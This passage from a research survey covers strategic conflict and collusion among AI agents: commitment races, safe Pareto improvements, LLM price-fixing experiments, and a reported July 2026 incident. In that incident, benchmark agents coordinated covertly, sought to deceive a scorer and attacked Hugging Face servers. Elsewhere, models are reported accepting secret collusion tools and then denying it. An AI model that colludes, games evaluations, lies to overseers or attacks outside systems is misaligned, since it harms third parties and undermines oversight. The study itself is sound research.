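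One reply is that a good reasoner wouldn't yield to a locked-in demand. An updateless agent picks the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its opponent, and sticks to it. It can refuse such demands because a policy of refusing discourages them. Kokotajlo objects that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents would race to do that too. Refusing also can't deter an opponent that has already locked in a demand because it expected a different policy.

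*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, addresses agents that commit before they have thought of some relevant possibility. When the agent they propose becomes aware of such a possibility, it revises its starting beliefs and uses them to reconsider its plan. This would help an agent that had never considered meeting a rival as stubborn as itself. However, a rival could exploit this by adopting an outlandish strategy just so that the agent notices it, takes it seriously and changes its plan in the rival's favour.

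Another option is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each side confirms or withdraws its own. That would prevent crashes caused by slow messages, but everyone has to accept the delay, and the agents may compete over the order in which they confirm.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could resist outside influence by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" and made only the narrower claim that the proposed solution keeps a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

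### Threats and contracts that exploit later movers

In Chicken the player who yields still gets something, but a victim of extortion can be left with nothing. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example. Agent 2 has a coin and can give it to agent 1 or keep it. Agent 1 can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Agent 2 normally keeps the coin, because agent 1 would never carry out a threat that destroys them both. But if agent 1 first deploys a smart contract that automatically triggers annihilation unless agent 2 gives up the coin, agent 2 gives it up. The threat is never carried out, so someone who looked only at the moves would think agent 2 had given the coin freely.

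Agent 2 could protect itself with a contract that forbids it to pay, but only if it deploys that contract first. Otherwise, agent 1's contract can punish agent 2 for deploying it. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with a British prime minister who is about to write secret orders for the country's nuclear submarines. Spies report that an enemy's submarines will strike if the orders call for retaliation, so ordering retaliation would bring on the attack it was supposed to deter. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, observe that deploying first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract, so contracts also create a commitment race.

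In their model a contract removes some of its owner's future moves from the game. With two players who see every move, an algorithm can work backwards from the end of the game and list what the first committer can force. Where the follower chooses between two branches, the leader can force outcome $x$ in one of them if it can also force some outcome $y$ in the other with

$$u_2(y) < u_2(x).$$

In the coin game, $x$ is handing over the coin and $y$ is annihilation. The algorithm is fast enough for a designer to check a two-party deal thoroughly, but the general problem with many contracts is PSPACE-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do the same for a market with many parties.

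Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They examine two escrow contracts that both hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. One is resilient, but in the other the seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive, and the buyer loses the deposit. Testers therefore can't tell whether a contract is safe from its purpose alone. Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game resilient when $k$ players can commit stays resilient when fewer can, so testers can start with the case where everyone can.

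Competition doesn't necessarily protect the later mover either. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), several vendors can sell to one buyer, who commits last. The first vendor's contract depends on what the others commit to, which lets that vendor sell at full price and take all of the buyer's gain. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a related attack from their earlier work on blockchain fees. The first user to commit gets a transaction processed for free and pushes the other users into a lottery for the remaining space. Every user gains at the expense of the miner, who would have collected the fees. The users collude without any prior agreement.

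### When cooperative agents disagree about fairness

Agents can fail to reach a deal even when none of them makes threats. Suppose two hospitals must agree on how to divide 100 crates of supplies, and the supplier sends nothing until they do. Hospital A could use all 100, and hospital B could use at most 50.

Economists have several standard definitions of a fair split. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here gives each hospital 50 crates. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so $a/100 = b/50$, and A gets about 67 crates and B about 33. If A's agent holds out for 67 and B's agent for 50, their demands total 117 crates and neither hospital gets any. Each agent would cooperate with anyone who asked for what it considers a fair share, but each treats the other's demand as bullying. In Kokotajlo's example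 of a disastrous race, two AI systems have committed to punish bullying, but one defines fairness by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and they end up at war.

AI agents that can read each other's code can still fail to coordinate. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. Suppose each principal expects the other's program to give in if it reads the code "always my slot", and otherwise to insist on its own favourite slot. Each principal's best reply is then to submit "always my slot". When both do this, the assistants choose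 different slots and both principals get 0.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on who should win may still agree to make conflict less destructive. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without anyone having to decide what a fair division would be.

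This is a safe Pareto improvement: a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. The main worked example comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Two countries want the same oil-rich desert and leave the decision to representatives:

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
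|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is always better than not raising one, so by default the representatives choose between the first two options and may end up at war. The countries can't simply agree on a compromise if each expects its own representative to win. Instead, both tell their representatives not to raise an army and to treat clashing demands without armies as a loss of 3. The representatives now face the same four pairs of payoffs as in the top left corner, so they should play the same way. If they would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each. Otherwise, the countries get the same as before.

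The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country also has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because an army beats an unarmed opponent. Finally, the representatives must treat the harmless clash as if it were harmful. Otherwise, the safety measure could make them reckless and leave them worse off than the danger did. In the Chicken game above, suppose a crash now pays each agent 1 instead of −10. If the agents still demand with probability 2/13, their average payoff rises from 2.69 to 2.95. If they respond to the true payoffs, demanding is never worse than yielding and sometimes better, so both demand and get 1.

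It is hard to verify what another side's representative cares about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore use promises that anyone can check afterwards. The players write "demand" or "yield" on slips of paper, reveal them together, and carry out whatever they had agreed for that combination. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. One of their games is Chicken with a crash payoff of −9 and an extra option for the second player, to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this alone, but 8 is more than the two can earn together in any other way. They agree on these payoffs:

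| | Second writes "yield" | Second writes "demand" |
|---|---|---|
| **First writes "yield"** | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **First writes "demand"** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |

Each number is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the strategic problem is unchanged and no outcome is worse for anyone. For example, the players get 5 and 3 by having the second player concede and the first pay it 3. If both write "demand", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both yield.

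The symmetric game has no such spare value, because every outcome except the crash adds up to 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore bring in an outside investor. If both sides demand, they avoid the crash but pay the investor enough to leave each with −10, the same as in a crash. With the payoffs at the start of this section, that payment is 26 and is due 2.4 percent of the time, so the right to receive it is worth about 0.62. The players sell that right in advance and split the price, which raises their average payoff from 2.69 to exactly 3. The investor must have no way to influence play, because it profits when both sides demand.

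The researchers also generated 50,000 random games for each number of actions per player from three to nine. Payments made safe improvements much more common, but tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use. So the bargaining problem partly returns, though with less at stake.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce that problem with programs that renegotiate. Each program predicts what the two default programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both sides propose the same improvement, the programs adopt it. Otherwise, they play their defaults. The two scheduling assistants could fall back on slot 3 and earn 1 each instead of 0. Under certain assumptions, each player always prefers to accept at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 in both the scheduling game and Chicken. The main assumption is that opponents won't punish a player for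 being willing to renegotiate. The programs also need to read each other's code exactly.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, thinks advanced AI will probably use safe improvements by default. Its 2026 research agenda focuses on how early systems might rule them out by accident. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a harmless target for threats in an emergency when no human can be reached. The concern is reasonable, but so far it is based on argument rather than observed failures.

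### Testing language-model agents

That harmless target is called a surrogate goal, the one idea here that researchers have built into language models. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The agent should give in to both threats equally often, so that the company can switch to the harmless one without losing leverage.

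Simply explaining this in a prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a method that detects the surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one and answers that in a fresh context. The translation method had the fewest side effects. In everyday situations that involved burning money, it changed the models' choices by only 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuning. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. An accidental finding may be the most useful. Before the researchers added instructions against it, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Any extortion test therefore needs a pointless threat as a control. Testers could then run the coin game, randomise who deploys a contract first, and see whether victims give in only when the threat is both real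 and binding.

Other experiments study agents whose announcements are not binding. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents announced what they would do and then acted, over ten rounds. Llama agents broke 98 percent of their announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill but 10 percent in one about a shared resource, so a good record in one game does not guarantee a good record in another. In a public goods game, GPT agents broke 97 percent of their announcements in the first round and 5 percent in the last. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a suite of 24 games that includes Chicken and a contract with a deposit, scores how well agents' actions match their commitments.

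*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) also includes a form of Chicken, with 100 ten-round matches per condition and non-binding messages that both agents send at the same time. A crash in this game scores 0, only 1 less than yielding. Players who randomise would demand two thirds of the time, compared with 2/13 of the time if a crash scored −10, so the results may not carry over to dangerous conflicts.

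To test for races, experimenters could give two agents ten steps to read about each other and let each lock in a demand at any point. Each agent would see the other's demand only after a delay. If the agents lock in incompatible demands more often as the delay grows, ignorance of each other's demands is causing the conflicts. Experimenters could also use the logs to check how much each agent had read before it committed.

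In games like the one with the two hospitals, each agent could write down the split it considers fair before negotiating. Comparing those answers with the negotiations that failed would show whether they failed because of honest disagreement or hard bargaining. *CoopEval* already has agents propose contracts and choose one by approval voting. Running the same procedure with unequal players would show whose idea of fairness the chosen contract reflects.

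*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to look for models that rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), for example by recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives. A more direct check is to have the same agents play Chicken twice, once with a real crash if neither yields and once with a harmless substitute that they have agreed to treat as equally bad. If they refuse to yield more often with the substitute, it isn't a safe improvement.

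## Running and scoring a collusion experiment in a market

Two sellers who keep prices high hurt their customers, whereas the agents in the last section could mostly hurt only each other. To measure the harm to customers, an experimenter has to know what they would have paid if the sellers had competed. Experimenters can rarely observe that price in a real market, but they can calculate it in a simulated one because they write the demand formula.

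### A market with a known competitive price

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells

$$q = 12 - 2p + r$$

units when it charges $p$ and its rival charges $r$. Its profit is $p(12 - 2p + r)$. For a fixed $r$, profit peaks where $12 - 4p + r = 0$, so the best reply to the rival's price is

$$p = \frac{12 + r}{4}.$$

In the competitive benchmark, both sellers play their best reply to each other, and each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32. If they instead agree on a common price $p$, each earns $p(12 - p)$, which is highest at a price of 6. Each then sells 6 units and earns 36.

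Each seller is tempted to break the agreement. If its rival keeps charging 6, a seller does best by charging 4.5. It then sells 9 units and earns 40.5, while the rival's profit falls to 27. If the sellers could choose only between prices of 4 and 6, they would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which "cooperation" means charging 6.

In a single round, a seller earns more by undercutting, but sellers who meet repeatedly can deter this by threatening to compete afterwards. Suppose each charges 6 until somebody undercuts, and 4 forever after that. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round.

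1. Holding the price at 6 earns $36 + 36\delta + 36\delta^2 + \dots = 36/(1-\delta)$.
2. Undercutting earns 40.5 once and 32 in every later round, which comes to $40.5 + 32\delta/(1-\delta)$.
3. Holding is at least as good if $36 \ge 40.5(1-\delta) + 32\delta$, so

$$\delta \ge \frac{40.5 - 36}{40.5 - 32} = \frac{4.5}{8.5} \approx 0.53.$$

Sellers need less patience to sustain a lower collusive price. At an agreed price of 5, each seller earns 35 and could earn at most 36.125 by undercutting, so a discount factor of 0.27 is enough.

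This assumes that the rival always notices a price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the rival a probability $\rho$ of noticing. In this market, the threshold becomes $4.5/(4.5 + 4\rho)$, which is 0.69 if the rival notices half of all cuts and 0.92 if it notices one in ten. Collusion therefore depends on what each seller can observe, much as cooperation between programs depends on transparency.

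### Scoring an observed price

The usual score comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. It places the average profit $\bar\pi$ on a scale from competition (0) to monopoly (1):

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

Here $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ is the profit at the joint optimum. If both sellers charge 5, each earns 35 and the score is $(35 - 32)/(36 - 32) = 0.75$. The price is halfway from 4 to 6, but the sellers earn three quarters of the extra profit because profit changes little near its peak.

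The score falls as the price rises above the monopoly price. Two sellers who charge 7 also earn 35 each and score 0.75. At 8 they earn 32 and score 0, although their customers pay twice the competitive price. Experimenters should therefore always report the price along with the score. Several published results look quite different when both numbers are available.

### From trial and error to language models

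Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price in every situation. It usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one. It then adjusts the estimate for the price it picked towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the situation that followed. In the main experiment, two programs each chose among 15 prices, and the situation consisted only of their two prices from the previous round, so each program's table had 3,375 entries.

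The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate, yet they learned to charge well above the competitive price, with scores between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. But they were slow. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour, though prices began to rise much earlier.

Some evidence also comes from a real market, German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found, as Keppo and colleagues summarise it, that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This is what we would expect if the algorithms soften competition with each other. If they simply helped each station set better prices, a lone adopter should also have gained.

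Language models removed the long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in charge of each seller's price for 300 rounds. Their design has become the template for later work:

- **Check competence first.** They chose GPT-4 because it did best at pricing as a monopolist. A model that can't find the best price without a rival can't tell us much about collusion.
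- **Hide the formula.** Each agent knew its own costs and saw up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, along with its own sales and profits. It had to learn demand from experience.
- **Allow notes but no messages.** An agent could write down plans and insights for its next round. It could reach the other agent only through prices, and the prompt didn't mention that the rival was a computer.
- **State an innocent goal.** The prompt asked for maximum long-run profit and said nothing about colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars.
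- **Vary the currency.** They multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10, since a language model may react to the size of a number.

The last precaution matters more now than it did then, because the numbers from the standard market in this literature may be in a recent model's training data. That market has a unit cost of 1, a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. The prompt with repeated instructions not to undermine profitability led to profits close to monopoly. The other prompt, which included the fact that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, led to lower prices and profits. Agents with the first prompt also stated this fact when asked, so the difference came from emphasis, not information. In a 2026 revision, they report that their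 results also hold for GPT-5.2.

### When the sellers differ

In most of these experiments, both sellers use the same software with the same goal, which makes coordination easier. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. Their standard agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, prompted with a discount factor of 0.95. They ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run once all prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive rounds.

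| Sellers | Rounds to settle | Average price | Reported rise over competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| **Two impatient agents** | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| **One patient, one impatient** | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| **One sees rival prices, one doesn't** | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| **32-billion and 14-billion models** | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |
| **Language model and fixed Q-learner** | Never | 1.51 | 2% |
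| **Language model and active Q-learner** | Never | 1.58 | 8% |
| **Three patient agents** | 208 | 2.00 | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 542 | 1.63 | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | Never | 1.51 | 3% |

Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in the final round, averaged over the runs.

A 22 percent rise is large here because the monopoly price is only 31 percent above the competitive one. If both sellers charge 1.80, their profit score is about 0.9, at the top of the range that Calvano and colleagues found. At 1.62 the score is about 0.5, so an impatient rival cuts the gain from collusion roughly in half.

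Unequal data had a larger effect. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices chose 1.60 early on and stayed there. The other seller tried a higher price, got no response and settled at 1.55. The researchers interpret this as weakened collusion, but it may not be collusion at all. Under their demand formula, the most profitable response to a rival that stays at 1.60 is about 1.53, so the better-informed seller was close to simply maximising its own profit.

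Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not protect customers. The larger model held a fairly steady price, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. This took more than twice as long as with equal models, but the final price was almost the same. When a language model was paired with a Q-learner, the Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually stopped trying to stabilise them. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage a mix of algorithms. That may help for now, but Q-learning is a poor choice for most firms, and a market of different language models would probably behave more like the pair of unequal models.

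Keppo and colleagues understate the price rises in larger markets because they measure every rise against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and their demand formula puts it at about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Measured against these prices, the rises are 46, 23 and 15 percent instead of 36, 11 and 3. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but even the lowest price among them stayed well above the competitive one. Adding sellers beyond three does seem to weaken collusion, but the experiment doesn't show that five are enough to end it.

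Fish and colleagues, on the other hand, describe their results as robust to sellers using different pricing agents. The two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest, because Fish and colleagues ask whether prices stay above the competitive level, while Keppo and colleagues ask how far they fall. In most of the mixed pairs, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level, so it is fair to call near-monopoly prices fragile, but not high prices in general.

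### Telling collusion from a failure to compete

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers may be bad at setting prices. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study of Q-learners that chose how much to produce. The learners restricted output, which looked like collusion, but they did so even more when they had no memory and cared only about the current round. Such learners can't punish anyone, so their high prices were probably mistakes.

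The distinction matters because a firm will replace software that loses money by mistake but has good reason to keep software that colludes well. Economists therefore usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. This definition doesn't require showing that the software intends anything. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, likewise use "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects.

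#### Force a price cut

The most direct test is to override one seller for a single round and watch how the other responds. In the worked example, the experimenter would wait until both sellers charge 6, cut one seller's price to 4.5 and then hand back control. The cut gains that seller 4.5. If the rival responds with a price war at 4, each round of it costs the seller 4 compared with charging 6. One round of the price war leaves the cut profitable, but two make it a loss if the discount factor is at least 0.67. Temporary punishment can therefore be enough to deter price cuts. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to the old price.

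Even a seller that cares only about its current profit would charge less against a cheaper rival, so a lower price in reply isn't enough to show punishment. In the example, such a seller's best reply falls from 4.5 to about 4.1 when its rival's price drops from 6 to 4.5. To test for punishment, the experimenter should add up the profits of the seller that cut its price, over all the rounds until prices recover, and compare them with its profits over the same rounds in a copy of the run where nobody cut. If the cut raised its total profit, punishment is not what keeps the price high.

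Using a less direct method, Fish and colleagues found that agents lowered their prices after a rival did, and that the effect faded over several rounds. This fits punishment, but ordinary competition could produce some of the same correlation. Their experiment on the agents' notes gives more convincing evidence. They went back to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose again. It set substantially higher prices than before, while notes about undercutting lowered prices. Plans to avoid a price war were therefore one cause of the high prices, whether or not the rival would have started one.

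#### Remove patience or memory

If punishment keeps prices high, they should fall to the competitive level when agents ignore future profits or can't remember the past. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the score fell from over 0.8 to 0.16. Most of that 0.16 could be rounding, because the programs could choose only from a fixed list of prices, and a price one step above the competitive price would score about 0.12. Programs without memory also scored only slightly more than rounding would explain.

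The DeepSeek agents passed this test too, since two impatient ones charged the competitive price. GPT-5-mini agents failed it when Keppo and colleagues repeated the experiment with that model. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, barely above cost. This earned each only about a tenth of the competitive profit, so they weren't maximising even their immediate gain. Two patient agents made the opposite error and charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price.

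Keppo and colleagues conclude that the earlier patterns hold for GPT-5-mini, because prices fell to 2.00 with unequal patience and 2.09 with unequal data. But measured by profit, the unequal pairs colluded more successfully. If both sellers charge the average price, the pair with unequal patience scores about 0.97 and the pair with unequal data about 0.83, while the two patient agents score only about 0.14. With only five runs per condition, the safest reading is that GPT-5-mini was pricing badly and that these runs provide little evidence about how differences between sellers affect collusion.

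#### Change the wording

An effect that depends on one phrase in the prompt may be an artefact of that phrase. A prompt can also shift prices without affecting collusion in the expected way. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the standard two-seller market, with 20 runs per prompt:

| Prompt | Average price | Profit score |
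|---|---|---|
| **Maximise profit** | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| **Maximise profit, and collude** | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| **Maximise profit, and avoid collusion** | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| **The same, with a definition of a cartel** | 2.07 | 0.01 |

The instruction to avoid collusion seemed to work when judged by the score alone, but customers paid more than when the agents were told to collude, and the sellers earned less. The paper treats this as a loss of rationality in a small model, and reports that similar prompts worked better on GPT-5.4. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, an instruction to avoid collusion pushed GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost in most conditions. An honest firm can't assume that such an instruction will make its agent compete normally, and should test how the agent responds to it.

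#### Don't rely on the agent's reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, reasoning that looks innocent is no evidence that its prices are competitive. In the same position paper, adjusting the small model's internal activations produced scores ranging from 0.01, almost perfect competition, to 0.78. Seven language models judged how collusive the written reasoning was, and their judgements did not track the change in behaviour. What a model writes can still affect prices, as the notes did in the experiment by Fish and colleagues.

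### When agents can talk or take secret tools

Collusion is easier to recognise when agents can message each other, because the agreement appears in their messages. The experimenter then needs the price benchmarks only to measure the harm. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices in a simulated auction, although their only stated goal was to maximise profit. One agent proposed that the sellers "set all asks at 63 next cycle". In February 2026, the AI-testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded competing agents to agree on common prices in Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run simulated vending-machine businesses.

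These agents already had a channel, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, asked whether agents would accept a means of colluding if offered one. They used two four-player games, a bluffing card game and one about sharing a polluted river and an orchard. An agent could accept or refuse a tool for colluding with one partner, either a private channel or secret strategic hints for the pair. The tool became active only if the chosen partner also agreed, and refusing carried no penalty.

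The standard offer openly called the tool secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models still accepted at least 98 percent of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. Both often accepted the same tools when the offer left out the word "unfair" and any talk of opponents. Zeng and Rudzicz later tested four newer models and found the same sensitivity to wording. The acceptance rates, in percent, were:

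| | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted harmless tools described in the same neutral words at most 37 percent of the time, which suggests that they don't accept everything worded that way. The goal also mattered for some models. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14 percent of the time instead of 100 percent, though it still always accepted the channel.

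Acceptance didn't always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the hints, and Claude refused, so only 3 percent of those offers produced a working tool. A single agent that refuses can block a two-player conspiracy, as long as the others don't learn to avoid that agent.

To see what effect the tools have, Zeng and Rudzicz let four small open-weight models continue playing. In the card game, players with a private channel challenged other players' claims in 31 percent of cases instead of 98, and their average score roughly tripled. This resembles two monitors that stop reporting each other. Nobody has shown the same effect with the newer models, which only decided whether to accept the tools.

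A bluffing game is also an odd test of scruples, because players win by deceiving each other. I expect agents would accept the same offer less often in a realistic business setting, where it might look like a crime.

In a follow-up to the experiment, Zeng and Rudzicz asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool, and told them that the observer would see only their answer. Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the secret tools, the two OpenAI models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never denied it. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting most of the fair tools, so its answers may reflect a general wariness of evaluators. Either way, experimenters should use the logs to determine whether an agent accepted a tool, rather than rely on its answer.

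### Do laboratory results carry over to real markets?

There are good reasons to doubt that collusion in a simulated market predicts collusion in a real one. A simulated market usually has two sellers, unchanging demand and prices that everyone can see. Real sellers face new competitors, changing costs and customers who don't compare every price, and their managers can overrule the software. An agent told to maximise long-run profit in a small closed market may also be reproducing the standard answer to a similar textbook problem.

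The position paper replies that simple lab experiments probably understate the danger, because real markets have regular seasons, stable competitors and long relationships, all of which help people collude. This argument is only half convincing, because a simulated market with the same two sellers and constant demand for hundreds of rounds is more stable than any real one. A better reply is that the effect persists when the simulation is made somewhat more realistic. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they added random variation in demand or made one seller's product more attractive, and the position paper found that noise, if anything, made collusion worse.

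Speed is less of an obstacle to collusion than it was. Two patient DeepSeek agents took about 195 rounds to settle on prices, which is about eight days at one price change an hour. But Keppo and colleagues ended each run soon afterwards, so their experiment doesn't show how long an agreement would survive a change in costs or a new seller.

Collusion can spread without firms intending it. A manager who tries several prompts and keeps the most profitable one could end up with the wording that led to near-monopoly profits in Fish and colleagues' experiment, without thinking about competitors. Fish and colleagues mention airlines and a large Chinese second-hand marketplace among the early users of generative AI for pricing. They also cite evidence that markups have grown faster at firms with AI pricing, though these firms may differ from others in many ways.

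The laboratory evidence is strongest for markets with two or three sellers who watch each other's prices and use similar software, but it is a poor guide to how much prices would rise. To find out, researchers could follow the example of the German petrol stations and compare markets where one seller has adopted a language model with markets where all of them have, before and after each adoption. Costs and demand would still be uncertain, so they couldn't calculate an exact score. But if margins rise only when the last competitor switches, better pricing by individual firms would be a poor explanation.

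## A real case: the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from games that researchers designed. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI colluded on a large scale outside any such game. Investigators had no payoff table or competitive price to compare the agents' behavior with, so they had to infer from messages and transcripts what the agents wanted and what they gave up for each other.

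OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them turned a shared internal service into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also copied some private data and code.

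Most of what we know comes from two accounts published on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) presents the company's own findings, and a technical report gives more detail.

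The main board began on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found the answers. They spent most of their later work looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

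This was collusion, because the agents coordinated to get passing scores in a way that defeated the purpose of the test. As with the price-fixing sellers, an outsider bore much of the harm.

### How the agents worked together

The agents divided up the work. Some looked for security flaws, some for login details, and others mostly coordinated. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. It had a lot of influence for one agent, but most agents on the board weren't following its orders.

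Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer announced a risky test and never reported back, and within ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat it. Other agents left scripts running that would send information to the board after their runs had ended, when they could no longer use the information themselves.

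While cooperating, the agents also overwrote each other's files, ignored requests to pause and spread false theories about how the system worked. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. But an agent working alone could not have done some of the experiments.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

To avoid getting in each other's way, the agents developed rules. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or announce a plan and wait to see if anyone posted VETO. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked the agent that had replaced it.

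A hold wasn't a commitment in the strict sense, because nothing on the board enforced it. Many agents obeyed holds anyway, probably because the rules mostly prevented collisions that would have hurt everyone. Agents that want the same thing don't need binding commitments to coordinate, though they do need to know who is doing what.

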